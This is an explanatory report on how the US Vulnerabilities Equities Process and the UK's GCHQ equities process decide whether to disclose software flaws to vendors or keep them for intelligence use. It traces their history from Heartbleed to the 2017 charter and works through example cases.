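# Vulnerability equities processes and the choice between disclosing software flaws and keeping them for espionage

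## Why one software flaw poses a choice between security and espionage

A vulnerabilities equities process is how a government decides what to do with a software or hardware flaw that its agencies know about and the maker does not. Such a flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in a product or its design that someone could use to break in or do harm. If the agency discloses the flaw to the vendor (whoever makes or maintains the product), the vendor can repair it for every user. If the agency retains the flaw, or keeps it secret, its own hackers can go on using it against foreign governments, terrorists or criminals until somebody else finds and fixes it. The United States has had a formal procedure for this choice since 2010, at least on paper, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). In Britain, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ runs a counterpart called the UK Equities Process.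 An "equity", in American usage, is an agency's stake in what happens to a flaw. The Department of Energy has one if the flaw is in equipment that controls the power grid, and the CIA has one if the same flaw would let it read a foreign ministry's mail.

### The life of a flaw

Heartbleed, the flaw that did most to bring the American procedure into public view, was in OpenSSL, a free library of code that websites use to encrypt their traffic. Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, traces it to a mistake made in 2011 by a German graduate student who was an unpaid volunteer on the project. A British consultant approved the update that contained it. Thousands of large companies used the code, but none of them reviewed it, and the flaw remained there for more than two years. An attacker who knew of it could steal information that encryption normally protects. Mozilla's *VEP History*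 (2017) gives an estimate that two thirds of the world's web servers had the flaw.

To attack a system through a vulnerability, someone has to build an exploit, a working tool or method that uses the flaw to get in. An exploitable flaw that is neither public nor known to the vendor is called a zero-day, because the vendor has had zero days to fix it. Equities processes deal mainly with zero-days, which are useful to spies because the target has no patch to install. Agencies find some themselves and buy others. EPIC's *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, a briefing by an American privacy group, cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, spent $25 million buying them in 2013.

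Neel Mehta of Google's security team found Heartbleed around 21 March 2014 and reported it to OpenSSL on 1 April. A private report like this normally starts coordinated disclosure, in which the vendor writes a patch to fix the flaw and both sides keep the details quiet until users can get it. Finders often set a deadline so that the vendor cannot delay indefinitely. Google generally allowed 60 days for a critical flaw and seven for one that attackers were already using, according to Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure*.

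Heartbleed was kept quiet for less than a week. On 3 April researchers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found the same flaw independently. Finland's national cyber security centre began warning OpenSSL's developers and the makers of operating systems and appliances that might contain the code, but the details came out before it had finished, according to a message of 8 April in the mailing-list archive of Openwall (2014). The Sydney Morning Herald compiled a timeline of who had learned of the flaw and when. According to bennyboy64's summary on Slashdot, *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*, Red Hat alerted several other makers of free operating systems in the early hours of 7 April, a few hours before everyone else found out.

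A flaw can still be exploited after it is disclosed, because a patch protects only the systems on which someone has installed it. Attackers can use the update notice to find out where to look, compare the old code with the new, and write an exploit for machines that have not been updated. Disclosure can therefore increase the danger to the owners of those machines. An agency accepts this risk when it discloses a flaw, but if it keeps the flaw secret, nobody has a patch and it is hard to tell who else has found the flaw. Google, for example, is not thought to have seen any attacks using Heartbleed before it reported the flaw. Yet the Illawarra Mercury reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, soon produced information suggesting that somebody may have used it as early as November 2013.

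### One agency, two missions

The NSA and GCHQ both break into the communications of foreign targets and protect their own country's systems. A GCHQ division, the National Cyber Security Centre, handles the protective work, as the Information Assurance Directorate did at the NSA before 2014. During the Cold War these two jobs seldom conflicted. Healey (2016) points out in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the Soviet Union used its own communications technology, so breaking it put no American company at risk. With the internet, everyone came to use similar or identical products.

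The President's Review Group, a panel that Barack Obama appointed after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013, explained the problem in its report that December. An army that finds a flaw in its own communications can secretly order its people to fix it. It cannot give such orders to the many civilian owners who run commercial software, though the military now depends on their systems as well as its own. Vendors have to release patches for that software publicly, so adversaries can read the same notices and install the same updates. An agency therefore cannot keep a flaw open in an adversary's machines without leaving friendly users exposed to it as well.

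Stuxnet was a digital weapon that the United States and Israel designed to sabotage Iranian uranium centrifuges. It used five zero-day exploits, according to a passage by the journalist Kim Zetter that EFF (2015) reproduces. One of them relied on a fundamental flaw in Windows. Until that flaw was patched, it left millions of machines around the world open to attack, even though the centrifuges were all in one country.

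Some flaws pose an easier choice than others. Healey imagines the NSA or CIA getting hold of a zero-day in a Russian-made S-400 air defence system. No American business runs one, so keeping the flaw secret does the public no harm. A flaw in a Chinese firewall with few American customers is nearly as easy a case. The hard cases are flaws in shared infrastructure, the software and hardware that both a country and its rival use, and they get harder the more widely the country itself uses it.

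The loss to intelligence agencies from disclosing a flaw is easy to underrate because their successes stay secret. Daniel (2014), in *Heartbleed*, a White House post by Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, writes that disclosure can mean giving up intelligence that could stop a terrorist attack or the theft of intellectual property, or uncover worse flaws that hackers are already using. *The Equities Process*, by IPCO, the body that oversees GCHQ's decisions, adds that such intelligence can help identify people who sexually exploit children. In the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*, Rob Joyce, who held Daniel's post under Donald Trump, likened disclosing every flaw to unilateral disarmament. He argued that criminals and hostile states would keep hunting for flaws, and that US disclosures would be unlikely to close the holes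 they use because the US government cannot see what they have found.

Joyce's last point assumes that two searchers seldom find the same flaw. Heartbleed is a counterexample, because two finders discovered it within two weeks, but one famous case is weak evidence about the average. Joyce also called keeping every flaw irresponsible, while noting that many nations do it. A policy between keeping every flaw and disclosing every flaw requires someone to weigh each one, which raises the question of who should do it.

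An agency with both missions may not weigh them evenly. The President's Review Group worried that people whose work is breaking into systems would be reluctant to see a patch lock them out. It also noted that a successful intrusion brings new intelligence to the attention of senior managers, while steady defensive work offers few chances for recognition. The panel recommended moving the Information Assurance Directorate out of the NSA. It conceded that attackers and defenders had strong technical reasons to share what they know, and wanted them to keep doing so after the split. The other remedy is to keep the agency from deciding alone by giving other departments a vote, which is the idea behind the American procedure.

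### How the American procedure came about

In the early 2000s the NSA settled these questions by itself. Healey describes a strong internal process based on the intelligence each choice would gain or lose, with the agency's director making the decision. This began to change in January 2008, when President George W. Bush issued a classified directive, *NSPD 54*. It gave five senior officials, among them the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence, 120 days to produce a joint plan for using offensive capabilities to defend American information systems. The officials acknowledged in their plan that a newly found flaw could set offensive and defensive missions against each other, and they recommended a process for resolving the conflict. A working group under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence then wrote one. Mozilla's list of the group's members includes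 the CIA, the FBI and the departments of State and Energy, but not the Department of Commerce, which might have represented the vendors.

The result was the first VEP policy, the U.S. Government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities*, dated 16 February 2010. It acknowledged that the government had previously had no common policy. It required agencies to submit flaws that were newly discovered and not publicly known, and it set up an interagency board to decide what to do with them, by majority vote if members could not agree. Agencies did not have to submit flaws they had found before the policy took effect. The NSA's defensive directorate served as the secretariat and was instructed to stay neutral.

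A former member of the National Security Council staff told Healey that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) was dormant in the years after 2010, and that the NSA kept using its own internal process without formally including anyone else. Mozilla also reports that many people believed the VEP was not operating by the spring of 2014.

The Review Group's report brought the subject back to the president. The panel argued that, for widely used code, removing a flaw serves the national interest better than spying with it "in almost all instances". It allowed temporary use of a flaw for an urgent and significant national security priority, if senior officials from every department with a stake approved first. The panel also wanted National Security Council staff at the White House to manage the reviews. Obama accepted the recommendations in January 2014, according to Healey, but the new policy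 was classified.

Heartbleed forced the government to talk about this choice. On 11 April 2014, four days after the flaw became public, Bloomberg reported, citing two unnamed people, that the NSA had known of it for at least two years and regularly used it to gather intelligence. Wittes (2014), in *NSA Knew About and Exploited Heartbleed---Unless it Didn't*, set out the denials that came the same day. The NSA's spokeswoman said the agency had learned of Heartbleed only when a private-sector report made it public. The director of national intelligence extended the denial to the whole federal government and added that any agency that had found the flaw earlier would have told the people responsible for OpenSSL. Healey believes the government had never before publicly said whether it held a particular flaw. Outsiders could not check the denial, but it was too categorical for officials to reinterpret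 later.

Michael Daniel's post followed on 28 April. It listed nine questions he would want answered before an agency withheld a flaw, including how much critical infrastructure relies on the product, how badly the government needs the intelligence, and how likely someone else is to find the flaw. Daniel wrote that the administration had "re-invigorated" its efforts to carry out existing policy and that the process leaned toward disclosure. According to Healey, Daniel had replaced the NSA as chair of the deciding board. Still, the commitment was weaker than the Review Group had asked for. The panel's "almost all instances" had become "the majority of cases", and the director of national intelligence had included law enforcement needs, as well as national security, as a reason to withhold flaws.

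The policy itself was still secret. EFF says it requested the policy under the Freedom of Information Act on 6 May 2014 and sued on 1 July. By March 2015 the intelligence director's office had released a few heavily redacted papers, apparently none newer than 2010, which gave EFF reason to doubt the talk of a revival. Government lawyers had removed every reference to "offensive" use of vulnerabilities, arguing that even admitting to it could seriously damage national security. They relented in January 2016 and released a new version. In that version, EFF reported, the government plainly conceded that its offensive and defensive missions conflict and confirmed that law enforcement might also want to use flaws. A federal court upheld the few remaining redactions in March 2016.

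On 15 November 2017 the Trump administration published a new charter, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). Calls for openness had grown since 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked a collection of NSA exploits, as Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) recounts. The charter gives priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity and makes disclosure the default unless the government can demonstrate an overriding interest in using the flaw. It also names the departments on the board, information that officials were still refusing to give EFF at the start of 2016. GCHQ (2018) published the British process for the first time on 29 November 2018 and acknowledged that it does not disclose every flaw it finds.

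### A rival's AI developers

Both governments designed their procedures around a choice between protecting their own public and spying on others. AI adds a newer reason to protect rivals as well. Anyone who copies a trained AI model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up, has the model. Terrorists or criminals who stole the weights of a dangerous model could use it against anyone, so a state may want even a rival's AI developers to have good security. But those developers probably run much of the same software as everyone else, and the state's own spies may be getting in through the same flaws a thief would use. If helping the rival means disclosing those flaws, the spies lose access to the developers' systems and to every other target that installs the patch. The state could instead offer help that doesn't involve disclosing them, but it is far from clear how much useful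 help of that kind exists.

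## How the US process takes a flaw from discovery to decision

The U.S. government has had public rules for handling zero-days since November 2017, when a new charter replaced its 2010 policy. The charter binds civilian staff, soldiers and contractors. It covers commercial products, open-source code, software the government built for itself, and the industrial control systems that run power grids and waterworks. Most steps have a deadline of a few business days, but a disputed flaw can spend most of its time in the few steps that have no deadline.

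### Which flaws have to go in

An agency must submit a flaw if it is both "newly discovered" and "not publicly known". The charter's first annex defines both phrases in ways a reader might not expect.

Any zero-day that the government has discovered since the original policy took effect in February 2010 counts as "newly discovered", even if an agency has had it for a decade. Agencies can still choose whether to submit flaws discovered before then. New information about a zero-day also counts as newly discovered, so an agency that had held a flaw since 2008 and then learned something important about it would arguably have to submit it. The exemption probably matters much less now, since little software from before 2010 is still worth attacking. Industrial equipment may be the exception, because owners keep it for decades.

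A flaw is "publicly known" if anyone can read about it on the internet or in a trade journal, or if the vendor knows about it, even if nobody else does. If an agency had found Heartbleed in 2012, when OpenSSL's developers were unaware of it, these rules would have required the agency to submit it. An agency that found it on 2 April 2014, the day after Google privately reported it to OpenSSL, would not have had to submit it, although the patch was still days away.

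That makes sense if the only question is whether to tell the vendor, who already knows. But it leaves a lot of government hacking outside the process. The board has no say when an agency breaks in through a flaw that the vendor knows about but hasn't fixed, or through a patched flaw on a machine whose owner never installed the patch.

The test is also hard to apply, because an agency often can't find out whether a vendor knows about a flaw without revealing it. So the agency has to judge for itself, and the other departments see only the flaws it decides to submit.

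### The board, the director and the secretariat

The Equities Review Board makes the decision. Its members represent ten bodies: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. Some departments also represent units with their own interests: the FBI in Justice, the Secret Service in Homeland Security, and Cyber Command and both the defensive and eavesdropping sides of the NSA in Defense. Each representative must have the authority to speak for the head of their agency. Other agencies can join for cases in which they have a stake, as the Food and Drug Administration might for a flaw in an insulin pump.

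Commerce, which had no place in the working group that designed the first version, now has a permanent seat. On the day of the charter's release, *Document* (Sauter, 2017) reproduced a statement by Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator. Joyce stressed that departments with protective missions take part, and that State and Commerce are there for their broader interests. Votes are hard to predict from the list of members because some departments have more than one interest. Justice prosecutes hackers but also wants to get into suspects' phones, and State reads intelligence reports but also worries about what allies will think. Software companies have no seat, though Willis McDonald of Core Security, which tests networks for weaknesses, told Threatpost that they should have one.

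An official at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for coordinating security policy, is the VEP director and is responsible for making the process work. The NSA, as the "executive secretariat", receives submissions, alerts the other agencies, keeps the records and writes an annual report.

In a 2016 Harvard report, former White House cybersecurity officials Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake objected to this arrangement because the NSA's two missions cast doubt on its neutrality, according to The Intercept's *Ex White House Officials Criticize Vague Rules Around Disclosure of Hacking Tools* (2016).

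The charter came out the next year and left the secretariat at the NSA. It repeats the 2010 instruction to stay neutral and requires formal records so that others can later review how well the process has worked. NSC staff coordinate the process, on the principle that no single agency should lead it. The director can move the secretariat to another agency if that agency's head agrees.

A biased secretariat would be limited in what it could do, because it can't decide a case and the other departments can see each flaw that enters the normal process. But the secretariat works under the secretary of defense, whose department has a seat on the board and often a stake in the outcome. It also controls when the first deadline starts, because that deadline runs from when the secretariat acknowledges a submission, and the charter sets no limit on how long that may take.

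The NSA also submits some flaws itself. Anyone in government who finds a weakness in NSA-approved encryption, or in government-built equipment that the NSA has certified, must report it to the NSA. The NSA then takes responsibility for the flaw and submits it to its own secretariat. This arrangement is probably less worrying than it looks, because American agencies depend on that equipment and the NSA has a strong reason to want it fixed.

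### From submission to disclosure

The agency that knows of the flaw sends the secretariat a description of it, a list of the products affected, and a recommendation to disclose or retain it. The agency must do so "as soon as is practicable", but has no fixed deadline. The secretariat then has one business day after acknowledging the submission to notify a designated contact at every participating agency.

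Agencies with a stake in the flaw have five business days to say so and to accept or reject the recommendation. If any of them rejects it, technical experts from the submitting agency meet with the objectors and the secretariat, and they have seven business days to agree. If they fail, they draw up options for the board.

The board meets once a month, or sooner if a matter is urgent. When the interested agencies already agree, the board ratifies their recommendation, and the charter allows for a shorter timetable. If the agencies disagree, board members try to reach a consensus using a standard list of questions about risk and intelligence value. They can also choose options short of full disclosure, such as warning some users how to protect themselves. If they still can't agree, they vote. The 2010 policy called for a majority, but the public text of the charter doesn't specify the share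 of votes needed.

A vote produces only a preliminary decision, which becomes final unless an agency with a stake contests it within five business days. Disputes go up through the NSC's committees.

Once the government decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that submitted it should normally tell the vendor within seven business days "when possible". That agency is assumed to understand the flaw best, though it can ask another agency to make the disclosure. The disclosing agency must also follow up. If the vendor ignores the report or acts too slowly given the danger, the agency must tell the secretariat, and the government can look for other ways to protect people.

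If the government decides to keep a flaw secret, the board must reconsider that decision every year until the government discloses the flaw, the flaw becomes publicly known, or something else removes the danger. A flaw can therefore stay secret indefinitely if the board keeps renewing the decision.

### One flaw, two timetables

Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in a popular brand of office router and submits it on Monday 2 March 2026. In one case, the NSA recommends disclosure and everyone agrees. In the other, it recommends keeping the flaw to use against a foreign ministry, while Homeland Security and Commerce want it fixed. The table assumes that the secretariat acknowledges the submission the same day, every agency uses its full time, each period starts when the previous one ends, and the board meets on the third Wednesday of the month.

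| Step | Everyone agrees | Agencies disagree |
|---|---|---|
| NSA submits the flaw | 2 March | 2 March |
| Secretariat notifies the other agencies | 3 March | 3 March |
| Agencies claim a stake and respond | 10 March | 10 March |
| Experts' talks end | not needed | 19 March |
| Board meets | 18 March: ratifies disclosure | 15 April: votes to disclose |
| Defense Department contests the vote for the NSA | not needed | 22 April |
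| NSC upholds the vote | not needed | 1 June (invented; no deadline) |
| NSA tells the vendor | 27 March | 10 June |

The vendor can't start writing a patch until it hears about the flaw, which happens after 25 days in the first case and 100 in the second. The talks account for very little of the difference. They end one day after the March board meeting, so the second case waits 27 days for the next meeting. It then spends another 40 days at the NSC, a figure I invented because the charter sets no limit for that stage.

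Delay also favours agencies that want to keep a flaw. When an agency contests a decision to disclose, the charter puts the disclosure on hold until the NSC settles the matter. Nothing in the public text stops the NSA from using the flaw in the meantime. If the board had voted to retain the flaw and Commerce had contested that, Commerce would have gained nothing from the wait. The hold makes sense because the government can always disclose later but can't take a disclosure back. But every extra week at the NSC leaves the router's owners without a patch, and an agency that expects to lose can still gain time by contesting.

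If the April vote had supported the NSA's position and nobody had contested it, the vendor would not have been told about the flaw. The board would have had to review the flaw again by April 2027.

### What never reaches the board

The U.S. Government charter excludes some weaknesses from its definition of a vulnerability. These are misconfigured devices, ordinary features and engineering tools that an intruder can misuse, and products designed without security. The last group would include an industrial controller that obeys any command it receives. Excluding misconfigured devices is reasonable because the board decides what to tell vendors, and a vendor can't easily patch a customer's bad settings. The exclusion is harder to defend for the controller, because its maker could redesign it and might do so if the government pressed for it.

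Another exemption speeds up disclosure. Government staff don't need the board's permission to quickly disclose a flaw they find through security research or while responding to a break-in. If a Homeland Security team cleaning up a hospital's network finds the flaw that the intruders used, the team can report it directly to the vendor.

The exemptions that worry critics are in Annex C, which is classified. The public text gives only the general grounds for them, agreements with partners and sensitive operations. A flaw that a foreign intelligence service shared on condition of secrecy would presumably qualify. The agency holding the flaw records it internally and reports it directly to the chair of the board. The other members learn only how many exempt flaws each agency has. Commerce might learn that the NSA has a dozen, for instance, but not whether any are in software that American companies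 use.

Even when a flaw goes through the process, nondisclosure agreements and similar deals with foreign or private partners can limit what the government may tell a vendor, as the charter acknowledges. A company that sells the government an exploit has reason to insist on such terms, since the exploit loses most of its value once the flaw is patched. According to Threatpost, Andrew Crocker, a lawyer at EFF, objected when the charter appeared that agencies can keep some flaws out of the process entirely and that nondisclosure agreements can restrict even the ones that go in.

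An agency could avoid an unwelcome decision by buying exploits under nondisclosure agreements. Schwartz and Knake had proposed the year before that the government be forbidden to sign such agreements when it buys an exploit, according to The Intercept. Some sellers would probably refuse those terms or charge more, so the government would lose access to some exploits. Schwartz still called the charter a major improvement, although it did not include the ban. Outsiders can't tell how large this gap is without knowing how many flaws come with these agreements.

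### When someone else is already using the flaw

A decision to keep a flaw rests partly on a guess that attackers won't find it. Under the charter, any agency that discovers hackers using a flaw the board has decided to keep must tell the secretariat immediately. The agencies must then start discussing the flaw again by the next business day.

In another version of the router example, the board has kept the flaw. On Thursday 9 July the FBI finds criminals using it to break into law firms. It alerts the secretariat that day, and talks begin by Friday 10 July. The government can warn the firms before the talks finish, because the charter leaves agencies free to protect their own networks and to alert anyone under active attack.

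The rule reopens the case, but it doesn't require disclosure. The agencies must agree "expeditiously" to disclose the flaw or reduce the harm another way, and if they can't agree, the question goes back to the board. The NSA could argue that the attacks are few and that the foreign ministry is still worth watching. The charter allows that argument, though it would be hard to win with victims already known.

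The rule also depends on somebody noticing the attack and recognising the flaw. Good intruders leave few traces, and the investigators who find those traces may not know which flaws the board has decided to keep. An FBI technician who had never heard of the router decision might take the flaw for a new one and report it to the vendor under the exemption for incident response. The public would get a patch sooner, but the NSA would lose its access without a discussion. On a plain reading, the reopening rule doesn't cover flaws under Annex C, because the board never decided to retain them, although the classified text may contain its own rule.

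### Whether the charter still applies

The charter still appears to be in force in late 2026. In *After the Flood* (September 2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel treat the VEP as the current American process and call for changes to it because they expect AI to uncover large numbers of new flaws. Daniel ran the process under Obama and would probably know if the White House had scrapped it.

On 12 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the NSA more authority over the security of the government's most sensitive systems. The memorandum did not cancel the VEP charter, though it did cancel two older directives, from 1990 and 2022, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026).

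A month later the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses AI models to find flaws faster and to get information about fixes to the people who need it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) traces it to an executive order of 2 June. Gold Eagle should seldom conflict with the VEP over flaws that companies and researchers send in for repair, since the vendor will usually know about them already or soon will. A flaw that a government-run model discovers is a harder case, because an intelligence agency might want to keep it. It is unclear whether such a flaw would go first to the clearinghouse or to the board.

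It is also uncertain who directs the process. The charter gives the job to the president's cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor", and the successor clause soon applied. Joyce left the White House in May 2018, and the administration chose Grant Schneider, the NSC's senior director for cybersecurity policy, to lead the board, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration picks new leader for Vulnerabilities Equities Process board*. Schneider left government in 2020, according to FCW's *CISO Schneider exits OMB for Venable post* (2020).

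By that precedent, the director is now probably Alexei Bulazel, whose title was still NSC senior director for cyber in February, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top NSC cyber official returns to academia* (2026). This is an inference from his job title, because the White House does not seem to have announced a VEP director. If it is right, the person responsible for an even-handed process also publicly advocates using flaws. Defense One's *Top NSC official wants to normalize offensive hacking* (2025) reports that Bulazel told a San Francisco conference in May 2025 that he wanted to make offensive hacking a normal tool of American power. That doesn't show how he would handle a particular case, and Joyce had also run the NSA's hacking unit before overseeing the charter.

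The condition of the NSC may matter more than the director's views. In *The Purge*, Julia Curlee (2026), a former NSC staff member, argues that the mass removals of 2025 broke the system the White House uses to coordinate other departments. Curlee describes the removal of career staff on loan from other agencies on the third day of Trump's second term, followed by waves of firings that April and May. Disputes over whether to disclose a flaw go through that same system, with no deadline, and a short-staffed NSC would probably take longer to settle them.

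## How the UK process decides, and where it differs from the American one

In the United States, ten departments and agencies share the decision about a flaw, and the White House settles their disputes. Britain leaves nearly all of this to GCHQ. The chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's defensive arm, normally decides the hardest cases. Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ, told The Cipher Brief in late 2017 that ministers and other departments were less involved than in the American process, which he thought was a feature of the British system.

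A case begins when an analyst at GCHQ or elsewhere in government finds a flaw, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*. But in the UK an "equity" means a vulnerability known to GCHQ, which may leave a gap. If a police force bought an exploit and never told GCHQ, the flaw it exploits would apparently not be an equity, and nobody would have to weigh whether to disclose it. The American charter, by contrast, covers the whole federal government.

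### From the technical panel to the chief executive

The Equities Technical Panel is the lowest level of the UK process. Its members are specialists from across the British intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, and IPCO also lists experts from the Ministry of Defence. Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director when GCHQ published the process in November 2018, wrote in a post quoted by Tech Monitor that some of the centre's best technical people took part in the day-to-day decisions.

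The GCHQ Equity Board is above the panel. Its chair is a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, who answers to the NCSC's chief executive for that work. Other departments send representatives "as required". The board presumably gets the flaws that the panel can't settle and those in which another department has a stake. Levy added that he and at least one other senior colleague, who stayed out of the daily work, could give the panel and the board independent technical advice.

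The words "as required" greatly affect who gets a say. The American Department of Energy can read about each flaw in the normal process and decide for itself whether the power grid is at risk. In Britain, someone at GCHQ apparently has to realise that a flaw affects hospital equipment and invite the health department, which can't ask to attend if it never hears of the flaw.

The board can refer a case to the Equities Oversight Committee, which also checks that the process follows its own procedures. The NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee and decides referred cases after hearing its advice. In the US, such a dispute would go to a vote. The chief executive's main job is cyber defence, which should favour disclosure.

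In "exceptional cases", the chief executive may also refer the decision to the director of GCHQ and, if necessary, to the foreign secretary, the minister responsible for the agency, according to GCHQ text quoted in SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*. Because the passage leaves that choice to the chief executive, a department that lost the argument would have to persuade the official who had just ruled against it to refer the case. An American agency with a stake in the flaw can itself contest the board's decision.

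Press accounts from 2018 differ on how a case moves through these levels. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reported that all three bodies had to approve a decision and that they consisted of industry experts. IPCO says the members are government specialists and officials, and that the committee handles cases the board chooses to escalate. IPCO's account is more reliable because its staff watched the board at work in 2019.

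### What would justify keeping a flaw

GCHQ presumes that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest. It may keep one secret only if there is "a clear and overriding national security benefit" in doing so, so usefulness alone isn't enough. ITPro summarised the test more loosely, saying that GCHQ keeps a flaw if knowing about it could work to Britain's advantage. Almost any serious flaw in software used abroad would meet that looser test, so the presumption of disclosure would have very little effect.

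Levy gave two possible reasons for secrecy. One was an overriding intelligence case, and the other was that disclosure might make the product's users less safe. If the maker of an old industrial controller has gone out of business, for example, attackers could learn where to look from a public warning while the owners would get no patch, so silence may be safer. The second argument is also convenient for an agency that wants to use the flaw, and it is weak wherever a working vendor could receive a private report and fix the problem.

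GCHQ groups its criteria into possible remediation, operational necessity and defensive risk. To see how they would apply, suppose GCHQ has found the flaw in the office router from the American example and could use it to read a foreign ministry's mail.

Under remediation, officials ask how they could reduce the harm from the flaw, and in particular whether there is a workable way to disclose it. They also ask whether disclosing it would damage national security. The first question is easy to answer if the router's maker still issues updates.

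To judge operational necessity, officials ask what GCHQ could do with the flaw, what intelligence it might bring in and how far the agency depends on it. If GCHQ can already read the ministry's mail by another route, the case for keeping the router flaw is much weaker. Officials also ask how disclosure might affect other operations or partners. For example, a patch might cut off an American operation that uses the same router, which would count in favour of secrecy.

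The questions about defensive risk concern everyone else who owns the router:

- How likely is somebody else to discover the flaw, and how likely are they to be able to exploit it?
- Which technology or sector stays exposed without a patch?
- How much damage could an attacker do?
- Could owners protect themselves in some other way, such as by changing a setting?

This assessment covers government departments, critical infrastructure, companies and private citizens in the UK and its allies. The criteria don't mention people elsewhere, although many of them may own the same router.

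The criteria also carry no weights, and they don't settle how much intelligence would justify leaving, say, 10,000 British offices exposed. Levy was unapologetic about this. In remarks that appeared in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, he described the process as complex and dependent on expert judgement about very detailed technical issues. That description is fair, but it means two honest panels could look at the same router and disagree.

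In his interview, Hannigan said that the British and American agencies release more than 90 percent of the flaws they find. By his account, withholding a flaw is justified only if nobody less sophisticated than the main Western governments is likely to discover it and wider public safety isn't at stake. He gave the 90 percent figure as a former insider, a year before GCHQ published anything. The figure also counts every flaw equally, so an agency could disclose 90 minor flaws, keep the ten most powerful and still report a rate of 90 percent.

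### After the decision

If GCHQ decides to disclose a flaw, it tells the vendor as soon as practicable. It follows ISO 29147, an international standard for reporting flaws, and doesn't publish the details until there is a fix. Hannigan said that GCHQ lets the company decide whether to name the agency as the source. Usually neither side wants the attention while customers are still installing the patch. Some companies give credit, and Tech Monitor reported that in 2018 the NCSC was among the top five finders in Microsoft's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws.

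In 2019 the NCSC reported a flaw in older versions of Windows that became known as BlueKeep. It let an attacker take complete control of a remote machine without a password, and Microsoft thought it serious enough to patch Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting. Weaver (2019), in *The GCHQ’s Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, gave three possible explanations for the report: GCHQ might have found the flaw and reported it straight away, used it for a while and reported it once an opponent had captured the exploit, or caught an opponent using it.

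Weaver thought all three histories would reflect well on GCHQ. But only the first would show the agency giving up a first-rate way into foreign computers while it alone still knew of the flaw. In the second, GCHQ would have left Windows users exposed for as long as it found the flaw useful. Weaver urged the agency to reveal which history was true, arguing that an opponent who had held the exploit would learn nothing new. Without that information, BlueKeep shows that GCHQ discloses some powerful flaws, but not that it does so early.

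If GCHQ decides to keep a flaw, it must review the decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence comes in, according to ITPro. "New evidence" is broad and could presumably include a conference talk about a similar flaw or a large British hospital group buying the affected product. The American trigger is narrower, since it applies only when somebody else uses the flaw, but it comes with a firm deadline.

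### Flaws that skip the process

SecurityWeek reports that the UK and the US each exempt flaws shared by the other from their equities process. This matters because GCHQ and the NSA work closely together. Hannigan said that the people at GCHQ who examine flaws discuss them with their NSA colleagues.

The exemption prevents one government from giving away a secret that belongs to the other. If GCHQ could disclose whatever the NSA passed on, the NSA would pass on less. The drawback is that a shared flaw may be reviewed only in the country that found it. Suppose the NSA shares a flaw in a brand of telephone exchange that few American companies use but half of Britain's local councils depend on. The American board might reasonably decide that the risk at home is small, and no British panel would have to consider the risk to the councils. GCHQ could raise the matter with the NSA, but the process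 wouldn't require it to.

Reports that outsiders send to the NCSC are also exempt, because the NCSC always discloses them. According to SecurityWeek, the centre began testing a reporting scheme with invited security specialists in March 2017 and quietly opened a reporting page on its website on 15 November 2018. GCHQ published the equities process two weeks later. A service like this almost has to promise disclosure, because few researchers would send flaws to a branch of GCHQ if they thought its hackers might keep them.

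### Whether the defenders belong inside GCHQ

The panel that reviewed American surveillance for Obama wanted to move the NSA's defenders into a separate organisation. Levy argued against doing the same in Britain. If the NCSC left GCHQ, he wrote, the other intelligence agencies would keep looking for flaws, and the NCSC would be "much less likely to see those vulnerabilities" or to have a say in what happened to them. He concluded the country would probably be at greater risk.

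Hannigan said the government tried several models before creating the NCSC, and placed it within GCHQ because the agency had most of the state's cyber skills and the secret data it collects under warrant.

Levy is surely right that separating the NCSC from GCHQ wouldn't stop the search for flaws. Whether defenders would see fewer of them depends on the rules. In the United States, the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security see flaws and vote on them, although neither is part of the NSA. Parliament could split the two British organisations and require GCHQ to submit the flaws it finds to both. The NCSC would still lose some of what colleagues learn from working together. Its specialists may notice that a flaw hasn't been submitted because they work with GCHQ's researchers, whereas an outside department sees only the cases that reach it.

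That closeness also means that an NCSC chief executive who rules against GCHQ's hackers is ruling against close colleagues. Ciaran Martin, the chief executive in 2018, was also a director at GCHQ. SecurityWeek quoted a British committee that had heard of "unresolved tensions" arising from the NCSC's place in GCHQ. Outsiders can't see how often a chief executive has made GCHQ give up a flaw it badly wanted, which would be the best test of Levy's argument.

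SecurityWeek read the arrangement as a sign that Britain's main concern is harm at home, but went too far in comparing it to giving the FBI the main role in Washington. The comparison depends on treating the NSA's secretariat as the American counterpart of the NCSC's chief executive, and the secretariat can't decide a case. Hannigan, who knew both systems, said the principles were "pretty much the same".

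In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, welcomed the British text's presumption of disclosure and regular reviews. But its objection went beyond the NCSC's position to the decision-makers as a whole, who seemed to come almost exclusively from the intelligence community. The Equity Board was the one exception, but GCHQ had not specified which other departments would attend. The alliance wanted seats for industry and non-governmental organisations.

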